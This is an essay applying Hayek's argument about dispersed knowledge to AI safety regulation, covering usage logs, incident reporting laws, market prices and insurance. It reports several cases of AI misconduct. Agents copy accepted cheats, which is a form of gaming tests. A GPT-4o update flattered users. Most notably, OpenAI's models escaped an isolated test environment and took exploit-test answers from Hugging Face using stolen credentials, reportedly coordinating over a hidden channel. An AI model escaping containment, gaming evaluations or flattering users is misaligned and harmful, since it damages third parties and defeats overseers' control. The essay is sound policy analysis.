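The premise is true of some hazards and false of others, and for several of them safety requires both general and local knowledge.

| Hazard | What experts can learn for all uses at once | What differs from one use to another |
|---|---|---|
| A medical alarm or chatbot misleads people | How its errors vary with patients, wording and equipment | Which patients it serves, how staff respond and what help is nearby |
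| Agents copy one another's cheating | Whether a model tends to copy what it sees | What the agents share and how the firm accepts their work |
| A criminal uses ordinary writing for fraud | How persuasively a model writes | What the user intends and where the link leads |
| A model helps someone build a weapon or break into a network | Whether it can, given good tools and prompts | Who is trying, and what materials and defences they meet |
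| A model produces sexual images of children | Whether it can | Almost nothing that matters for safety |

Hayek's argument is strongest against rules about misleading medical tools. Many local facts affect what counts as a safe setting, and hospital staff usually want to use those facts well. But a hospital that has never tested its alarm may know less about how well the alarm works than a researcher who has tested it elsewhere.

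Fraud also depends on local facts, but the criminal knows them first, and the victim or the victim's bank learns them later. Leaving precautions to the firm that supplied the writing software makes no use of this knowledge. For weapons and computer break-ins, the most important facts about the model are its general abilities, and the remaining facts concern attackers and their targets. A developer that must test for these abilities before release therefore loses very little by not knowing how a pharmacy uses its chatbot.

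Safety knowledge about teams of agents is partly local to a deployment. A laboratory can find out that its model copies cheats that have been accepted, and may be able to train it not to. If it can't, each firm needs to know what its own agents can see and which tests decide whether their work counts. The laboratory doesn't have that information, and the firm may not realise that it matters until someone tells it about the experiments.

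## Whether a regulator can obtain knowledge of deployments

Local knowledge is an obstacle for a regulator only if the regulator can't obtain it. The second premise of the Hayekian argument is that the regulator can't, at least not in a usable form or in time. Hayek's reason was that statistics can't capture knowledge of time and place, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ.

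### Sunstein's reply to Hayek

From 2009 to 2012, Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. His 2015 paper *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Knowledge Problem* treats two ideas about regulation as indispensable, Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge and the principle that officials should measure how their rules affect people's welfare. The two are in tension because officials may lack the information they need to measure those effects. But Sunstein thinks regulators usually know a good deal. Hayek claimed that statistics cannot take direct account of time and place, and Sunstein calls this "a mystification", at least as applied to regulation.

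The tests of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems support Hayek, since each system needed its own alert threshold. But that local threshold is also a statistic. Hayek was thinking of national totals, whereas a modern database can keep a separate row for every hospital or even every alert. It can't contain a fact that nobody thought to record, such as the type of scanner in the hip-fracture example. Hayek's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because somebody has to choose what to record before knowing which differences matter.

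Sunstein concedes that statistics are inadequate for some purposes, and he proposes three ways for officials to learn more. They can invite public comment on a proposed rule, check later what the rule did, and run experiments, especially randomised trials. In the Nairobi trial, for example, the investigators didn't need the clinical officers to put their know-how into words, because a trial measures results regardless of what produced them. But it measures average results, so an officer deciding about one patient still has to rely on judgement.

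The blog's author finds these reforms useful but doubts that they are enough. The author criticizes Sunstein for "a rather flat view of knowledge", in which knowledge, information and data are more or less the same thing. The author also argues that agencies get weak feedback, because people who dislike the Department of Motor Vehicles have few alternatives, unlike diners who dislike a restaurant.

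The restaurant comparison works because the diner chose the restaurant and can taste the food. A patient whose discharge letter gives the wrong dose didn't choose the software that drafted it, and may never learn that software was involved. The hospital gets weak feedback too. The complaint about flat knowledge is stronger, but, as the blog's author acknowledges, it doesn't establish which activities statistics can't capture. People can count how often a chatbot misses a heart attack, though it is much harder to record how an experienced nurse senses that an alarm is wrong. A regulator that sets a maximum rate of missed emergencies needs that count but doesn't need a record of the nurse's skill.

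*Expert knowledge and the administrative state* takes a middle position in reply to Sunstein and the philosopher Joseph Heath. It argues that the reliability of experts depends on the institutions around them, that a centralised bureaucracy is a poor setting for expertise, and that government needs more internal competition and disagreement. This criticism of how states are organised implies that a better-organised state could obtain useful knowledge.

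### What people tell an agency that asks

American agencies already have a procedure for collecting dispersed knowledge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. If it ignores an important point, a court may strike the rule down as arbitrary. In *Beyond APA Section 553* (2023), the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee treats this procedure as a partial solution to Hayek's problem.

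The procedure collects knowledge unevenly. The firms a rule will bind often have the best private information about the problem, and they have no duty to present it fairly. Lee cites an estimate that a comment letter can cost $100,000 or more. Firms can also send so much technical material that other people can't keep up, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

Suppose a regulator proposes a demanding test for medical chatbots. Passing it would cost a pharmacy chain $2 million and spare the chain's five million customers an average of one dollar's worth of harm each. The customers have more at stake in total, but none of them will write to the regulator over a dollar. The chain has good reason to spend $100,000 explaining why the test is unrealistic. Its letter may well be accurate, and may contain facts about customers that the regulator could get nowhere else.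 But the regulator will hear much more about the test's costs than its benefits.

Lee warns against assuming that industry always dominates. Non-profit organisations send detailed letters too, and agencies employ scientists and economists who can judge technical claims. He also cites a study which found that three agencies often revised their rules informally after adopting them.

Some knowledge doesn't exist yet when the agency asks for it. Lee finds this second problem in Hayek's writings of the 1960s and 1970s, and distinguishes it from the 1945 problem of dispersed knowledge. Lee concludes that a rule should be a reasonable first step that the agency expects to change. For example, nobody can report in advance how users will react to a mandatory warning. The pharmacy chain can't foresee this about its own customers either, so its local knowledge gives it little advantage when the rule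 is first written.

### Who holds the records

Usage records show what people did, whereas comments contain what they choose to tell an agency. When Hayek's shipper noticed a half-empty steamer, nobody in another city knew unless someone sent a telegram. By contrast, when a hospital uses a model that runs on the developer's computers, both the request and the answer pass through those computers.

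Developers already count this traffic to bill for it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, found that all four vendors it examined record how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) go in and come out for each request. It judged that companies could comply in the near term with a rule requiring such records. The counts would help a regulator see how much people use a model, but not what for, since a conversation about soup may have as many tokens as one about chest pain.

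The text of the conversations is far more informative, and more companies have it than users might expect. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine leaked users' exact words. The trackers often received the user's email address as well. If advertising and analytics firms can receive this private knowledge as a by-product, a distant organisation could obtain it too.

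The best-known figures from such records concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The Australian Psychological Society therefore put the first group at 560,000 people and the second at 1.2 million.

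Before OpenAI published these estimates, a family or a therapist might have known about one such person. OpenAI could estimate from a distance how many there were, and could change the model's behaviour for everybody at once. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, retrained the model, and estimated that answers falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common in such conversations. In this case a central organisation collected and used dispersed knowledge, though it was a company rather than a state.

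The numbers are uncertain because the conversations are rare. If 500 of a million users are in serious distress, a detector that recognises 90 per cent of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, so it flags 0.145 per cent of users when the true share is 0.05 per cent. Halving the false alarm rate would cut the flagged share to 0.095 per cent, even if the users stayed the same. Checking a sample by hand helps, but people disagree too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular answers were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

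OpenAI also chose the definitions, and outsiders cannot easily apply different ones to the same conversations. The figures also do not measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse. A person may have been just as ill before using ChatGPT, or may have found help because of it.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

OpenAI was looking for problems it had already defined. Anthropic built a tool called Clio partly to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain, the tool works without anyone having to read the conversations:

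1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups on that basis.
3. The software discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
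4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

Analysts can then browse the groups, moving from broad topics such as writing to narrow ones such as dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to reading them.

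Hayek's statistician had to decide in advance which things to count as the same. Clio forms its groups after reading the conversations, so an unexpected use can appear as its own group. In one case it grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked innocent, but investigators found that the accounts were being used together to produce spam. Apart from the spammers, nobody on the spot could have known this, because the evidence was the similarity between accounts.

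Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its safety filters. The filters had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed the strength of their monsters. They also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. Hayek thought a central authority would overlook small, particular facts like these.

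But the steps that protect privacy also remove local knowledge. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a business of 15 people or a village of 100. If one rural clinic uses a model in an unusual and dangerous way, step three or step five will probably remove that use from the results. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and can trace a group back to particular accounts, but only a few authorised staff see those results. Giving outsiders more detail would put privacy at risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that someone who adds specially written chats to such a system can extract private information from its summaries.

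### What logs show about supervision

People's habits in supervising AI are harder to observe than the topics they ask about, and they look like a good example of tacit knowledge. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied these habits in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had switched on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions.

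Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as beginners checking every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something looks wrong. An official who saw only the previous two numbers, without the interruption rates, might instead conclude that people become careless.

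Few programmers could say exactly what makes them interrupt an agent, yet the pattern is visible in the logs. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This is the usual Hayekian objection to a design standard, but the evidence for it came from a central database, which a regulator could consult before writing the rule.

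The February figures call for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and gains if regulators leave its design alone. It acknowledges that experienced users may have interrupted more because they were giving the agent harder work, and the logs don't show whether they noticed the mistakes that mattered. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company also announced in August that an automated check would by default review actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. A regulator who relied on the February figures would therefore have been using a pattern that formed under different settings.

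Anthropic sees much less when other firms build their own agents on its models. For the same study, it examined 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as looking up a record or sending a message. Claude classified 80 per cent of them as coming from agents with at least one safeguard and 73 per cent as having a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. But Anthropic couldn't reliably link calls to each other, so it had to judge each one separately. It couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated, or whether an employee checked the agent's work afterwards. It suspected many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

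The firm that deploys the agent could answer most of those questions quickly. Here the developer has a broad view of what agents do, and each deployer knows what its own agent's actions led to. A regulator that wanted both kinds of knowledge would have to get records from the developer and the deployers and find a way to match them.

### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs mostly don't show the results of advice. In the Nairobi trial, for example, logs alone would not have shown whether patients recovered. Tamkin and colleagues describe the same limit in Clio, which analyses conversations but can't observe what people do next. Clio also can't establish what a user intends, and it is unsuited to finding a single extreme case because it works by grouping similar conversations. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, that one conversation could matter more than all the others.

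Logs capture tacit knowledge only as far as it shows in behaviour. They record that a programmer stopped the agent, and perhaps the correction the programmer typed, but not the hunch that led the programmer to step in. Records of behaviour may be enough for a regulator to judge whether people can supervise agents well, but the regulator would also need to know about such hunches to tell people how to do it.

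The developer of an open-weight model may have no logs of its use. A hospital that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines keeps the only records, if it keeps any. A regulator could require hospitals to keep records and could inspect them, much as inspectors check medicine cabinets, but a criminal who runs the same model at home won't comply.

Even where a developer has good records, the regulator may not be able to see them. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outside researchers of an AI company's own usage data. It analysed about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford, Oxford and METR, but excluded conversations from its business subscription plans and from customers who build products on its models. It also reviewed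 every result before sharing it. The pilot could therefore reveal a lot about individuals but very little about how a hospital or a bank deploys a model. The obstacle was the company's policy and its promises to customers. A law could change what companies must share, though it would have to address the same concerns about privacy and trade secrets.

### Reports that firms must send

Several laws now require companies to report safety incidents to the state. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, an injury after developers lose control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of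 72 hours.

Under these definitions, most deployment-specific knowledge does not reach the regulator. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer with a heart attack to take an antacid, and the customer dies, the developer of the underlying model would not have to report the death under SB 53. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers more of the harm that arises in ordinary use. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to a person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider, so the deployer's knowledge of it can reach the authorities.

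It is too early to say how much regulators will learn from these laws. New York's law has not yet taken effect. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing yearly anonymised summaries in 2027.

Cars provide a longer record. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first figures on driver assistance, released in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months, including 273 involving Teslas and 90 involving Hondas. The agency warned against using these counts to compare the safety of the companies' systems, because it didn't know how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while a company without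 that connection may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, so Tesla's higher count may partly reflect better knowledge of its cars' crashes.

Companies can also omit important facts from their reports to a regulator. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal agency omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report. Officials could establish what had happened because the crash injured someone on a public street and was recorded on video. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the only evidence is often a conversation stored on the company's own computers.

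In medicine, many incidents go unreported even when nobody is trying to hide them. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national authority. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with the number of reactions that had occurred. In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions went unreported. There is little reason to expect better reporting of harm from AI systems. Doctors are trained to look for side effects, and patients usually know which pills they have taken, but someone harmed through an AI system may not know that one was involved.

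Low reporting would matter less if every company reported the same share of its errors. Suppose one company's medical chatbot causes 400 harmful errors a year. The company searches its logs carefully and reports 120 of the errors, or 30 per cent. A rival's chatbot causes 1,000 such errors, but the rival reports only 60, or 6 per cent, the rate implied by the median study of drugs. The safer chatbot looks twice as dangerous, and if the regulator acts on the totals, both companies will have a reason to stop searching.

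The reports can still alert a central authority to a new kind of failure that each hospital has seen only once. Sixty accounts of a chatbot confusing the same two drugs would be enough to prompt an investigation, even if 940 others were missing. To learn how common the failure is, the authority needs a proper sample from logs, inspections or a trial. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (November 2026), Esmer and Ozel call for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Common definitions would at least prevent two companies from counting the same error differently.

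An agency with subpoena power can require companies to hand over records. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Because so much AI use passes through a few companies, two subpoenas can cover records about hundreds of millions of people. But the agency has to know what to ask for, and it can't subpoena records the companies never kept.

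A regulator also needs a legally recognised reason to request records. An investigator who suspects a company of misleading its customers will look for different documents from one who wants to know how often a chatbot fails. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the federal government relies too much on laws written for other purposes and industries. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. On the question of knowledge, their case is stronger than Dickinson's view that general law is adequate, because an agency that deals with AI every day is more likely to know which records exist.

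*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026) recommends spending money on observing harms and responding quickly, and avoiding rules based on speculative harms. That suits a chatbot that gives bad advice, since a regulator can learn from early cases how to prevent later ones, but it is a poor plan for a danger whose first case might kill thousands of people.

### Whether AI lets a centre use local knowledge

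Clio depends on models that can read a million conversations, which no ministry's clerks could have done. Some economists think this kind of ability fundamentally changes Hayek's argument. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn know-how that once stayed with a worker into data that others can own and move, and can let a centre process far more data. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. The paper focuses mainly on firms, but a regulator could benefit in the same way.

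In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu considered whether AI could make central planning work better than markets. He thought this challenged Hayek only superficially, because Hayek cared about how people adapt to change and create new information, as well as how they process existing information. Acemoglu added that planners sometimes had the knowledge they needed. Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible. A regulator with perfect access to everyone's conversations could also abuse its power.

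Acemoglu saw a deeper challenge in the AI industry itself. Hayek relied on markets to keep decisions decentralised, but the companies leading the technology, which Acemoglu identified in 2023 as Google and Microsoft, were in the business of centralising information. A large share of humanity might end up getting its information from one model. He concluded that preserving decentralisation may require regulation. OpenAI's figures on distress illustrate his point, since one company could set the behaviour of a chatbot for 800 million people. If the state stays out, the company, rather than the hospital or family on the spot, will still make many of the decisions about how that chatbot responds to a suicidal user.

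Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that more computing power doesn't solve the real problem. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, the stock of what people already know, from knowledge, which arises when people act in a particular situation. He argues that AI is very good at collating information, but that some knowledge arises only when buyers and sellers have to make a choice, as in Dickinson's choice of house insurance, so no system can collect it beforehand.

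Davidson's reply is strong against a plan for a whole economy. No log records how many people would buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or what they would give up for it. A safety regulator often has a narrower question, such as how many of last month's customers described a heart attack and got the wrong advice. In Davidson's terms, the answer is information, and AI makes it much easier to collect. His argument is stronger when a regulator has to judge the future benefits of a model nobody has used, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require private verifiers to do.

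Davidson also explains that large companies can plan internally without running into the problem Mises foresaw because they buy and sell in outside markets. Those markets give them prices for steel, labor and office space, so they can tell whether a plan is worth its cost. A regulator can find the price of an extra pharmacist in the same way, but there is no market price for a missed heart attack.

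## Whether any price reflects the harm AI systems do

Even if regulators can't learn enough about deployments, leaving decisions to others is better only if something else uses local knowledge and accounts for harm to third parties. These are the third and fourth premises of the Hayekian argument. Price plays this role in the tin market, but Hayek expected it to do so only where owners pay for the damage their property causes. The prices of AI products, insurance premiums, share prices, interest rates and prediction market odds might each reflect the harms of AI, but only if somebody knows about a danger and gains by acting on that knowledge.

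### What customers pay for

If customers pay less for dangerous products, developers lose money by selling them. But customers can do this only if they can tell which products are dangerous. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof worked out what happens when they can't. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't.

Suppose three developers sell medical chatbots. A careful one spends 60 dollars a year on each customer, a middling one 40 and a careless one 20. A clinic that could judge safety would pay 75, 50 and 25 dollars for them, so all three sales would benefit both sides. But the clinic can't judge safety, so it offers the average, 50 dollars. The careful developer would lose money at that price and leaves the market. The two remaining products are worth 37.50 dollars on average, which is less than the middling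 developer spends, so it leaves too. Only the careless developer is left, selling at 25 dollars or less.

Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep such a market going. A brand helps if customers eventually find out what they bought, as they do when a car keeps breaking down. A clinic may never find out that its chatbot missed a heart attack, because the patient went elsewhere or died at home. Even published evidence doesn't always change what customers use, and some hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model despite it. Laufer and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that a safer product earns more revenue, and therefore that customers can tell which product is safer.

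The best argument for product markets is that customers often want things that also make AI safer. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that developers competing to sell coding assistants may produce more controllable models as a by-product. A programmer who asks an assistant to fix one function doesn't want it to rewrite the whole program, and notices at once if it does. The programmer has this local knowledge and can gain by switching to a rival. What a developer learns by keeping its model within such instructions may also help prevent much worse behaviour.

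Bryan and Teodoridis also describe how competition can work against safety. A developer gains an advantage by reaching the market first, but doesn't bear the full loss if its product turns out to be dangerous. It may therefore rush to release the product despite a risk that it knows about and regulators don't. Even for firms that care about more than profit, the effect of competition is unclear. Bryan and Teodoridis cite work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which a safer product is slightly worse for its buyers. Stronger competition makes the safer product harder to sell, but it also shrinks the profit that a firm gives up by selling it.

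All of this assumes that customers dislike the danger. Sometimes they like it.

### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

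OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

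Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's abilities and behaviour, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, comparing ratings and usage between a small number of users given the new version and people who had the old one. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

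OpenAI therefore had to choose between the users' ratings and the testers' unease, and it chose the ratings, which it later called the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to user complaints. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

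A chatbot can get good ratings for responses that lead to harm. Suppose 100 users are angry with their employers and ask whether to resign that afternoon. The chatbot praises the idea, 70 of them press thumbs-up, and a month later ten regret having resigned. The ratings reflect the 70 users' satisfaction but not the later regret, or the harm to other people, such as the children of a parent who resigned.

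The thumbs-up button is close to what a follower of Hayek would want a developer to consult, though it isn't a price. It collects small judgements from very many people, each of whom knows their own situation better than OpenAI does. Here those judgements pushed the model in a harmful direction, and a few experts at the centre were nearer the truth. The experts were the ones with tacit knowledge, since they couldn't fully say what was wrong.

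The episode also provides evidence for decentralised correction. Users' complaints helped get the update withdrawn within days, without any official having to act. Users could complain because the flattery was obvious, and OpenAI listened because it wanted to keep them. But they had to explain the problem in words. No price had changed, and a firm that looked only at demand would have seen people enjoying the product. Subtler flattery might have produced the same good ratings without the complaints.

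### The attack on Hugging Face

The users who liked the sycophantic update had at least chosen to use ChatGPT, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets, had no part in the OpenAI test that led to a break-in on its servers in July 2026.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only permitted outside connection was through a program for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym, and took solutions from its production database using stolen credentials and further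 flaws. OpenAI believes the models were trying only to do well on the test.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI agent system had broken in, though the company did not yet know whose it was. The system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the models the public downloads. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, OpenAI's staff first saw signs over the weekend of 18–19 July that their own models had escaped. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

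The incident also affected other outsiders. OpenAI found that its models had used accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. The computing company Modal told Fortune (2026) that one of its customers had left a way for anyone on the internet to run code, and that the agent had used it.

No product price could have reflected any of this, because the attack took place during an internal OpenAI test and involved no sale. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A customer choosing between ChatGPT and a rival had no information about the test and little reason to pay more for a developer that isolated its tests better. Hugging Face had a very strong reason to want better isolation, but no dealings with OpenAI through which to ask or pay for it.

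OpenAI did bear some of the cost. It told a security conference in August that its investigation had used three million hours of processor time and gone through more than seven billion logs. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that infrastructure experts value that computing at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI may have taken the processors from other research, but that is also a cost, and an employee said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. These costs give OpenAI a real incentive to prevent another escape.

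Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside specialists. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences. The $100 million was for future protection and wasn't an estimate of the damage. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request, that Delangue hadn't sued, and that nothing obliged OpenAI to pay. It added that paying would set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again. The Hayekian argument depends on such a price, but OpenAI, the company best placed to create it, had an obvious reason not to.

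*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, asked a Californian court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Hugging Face, the victim, isn't a party, and the non-profit seeks no damages, so even if it wins, OpenAI won't have to pay for the harm as a result of this suit.

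A buyer of tin doesn't need to know what caused a shortage, but Hugging Face couldn't seek payment from anyone until it knew whose models were responsible, and it learned that only when OpenAI told it. What OpenAI owes also depends on the cause. According to The Next Web, Delangue calls the event the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, which suggests a new problem for the whole industry, while some security researchers blame OpenAI for setting up its test environment badly. Determining the cause requires the records that Delangue asked for.

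### Insurance premiums

Insurance is a better candidate, because an insurer prices harm before it happens. In the simplest case, the premium is the expected loss plus the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a claim for $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000, and with 30 per cent added for costs and profit, the premium is $26,000. If a pharmacist reviewed every urgent conversation, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent and the premium to $6,500. The review would therefore save the chain $19,500 a year in premiums, and the chain will pay for it if it costs less than that.

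This is very close to the tin example. The manager only has to compare two amounts of money, without knowing how often chatbots in general miss heart attacks. The insurer can learn that from all its customers. It can also ask about local facts, such as whether a pharmacist works at weekends, and inspect the pharmacy to check. An insurer can win an unusually careful chain's business by recognising that care and offering a lower premium, but it has to pay the claims if it fails to recognise a careless chain. Insurers therefore gain directly from learning the facts of each deployment, while officials don't. If the chain has to pay the first $50,000 of a claim, it also keeps a reason to use knowledge it hasn't shared with the insurer.

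To set a premium, an insurer needs to know the chance and size of a loss, but for new technology it has few past claims to go on. It also covers only what its customer would otherwise have to pay, so if the law doesn't make the customer pay for a death, the premium won't reflect that death. For autonomous systems, it is uncertain who must pay. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, the law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the AI. It leaves open whether insurers will treat an intrusion by a model as an ordinary cyber event.

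Losses that occur together cause a different problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacy chains, each with a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million claim. Its average yearly cost is $20 million. If the claims are independent, the cost will very rarely exceed $35 million. If all the chains use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer instead has a 2 per cent chance of owing $1 billion. The average is still $20 million, but the insurer now needs to have $1 billion available to pay claims, and its premiums must cover the cost of keeping that money available.

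| 1,000 chains, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim | Average yearly cost | Cost in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Each chain's chatbot fails for its own reasons | $20 million | About $35 million |
| One fault makes every chatbot fail together | $20 million | $1 billion |

In Trium Cyber's *When an AI model went rogue*, a cyber insurance underwriter says the accumulation of risk and the question of liability matter more in the Hugging Face attack than whether it was the first of its kind. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that the reason was accumulated risk, since insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI supplier's mistake that caused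 thousands of losses at once.

Such exclusions became easier to use in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. Other policies are unclear about AI. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out that insurers wrote cyber policies with human attackers in mind, and advises companies to check whether theirs exclude or limit cover for losses that AI causes.

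An exclusion shows that an insurer doesn't trust its own estimate of the risk. But it applies equally to a hospital that checks every letter and one that checks none. Neither pays a premium for this risk, so neither can lower its premium by taking more care. In Hayek's terms, the exclusion fails to use the same local knowledge as a badly designed uniform rule. Each company still faces its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but only about losses it expects to have to pay.

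New specialist policies partly fill the gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Armilla first tests the system. If a chatbot answered correctly 95 per cent of the time in that test and later only 85 per cent, the policy could pay for the resulting loss. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links insurance to audits and tests against it.

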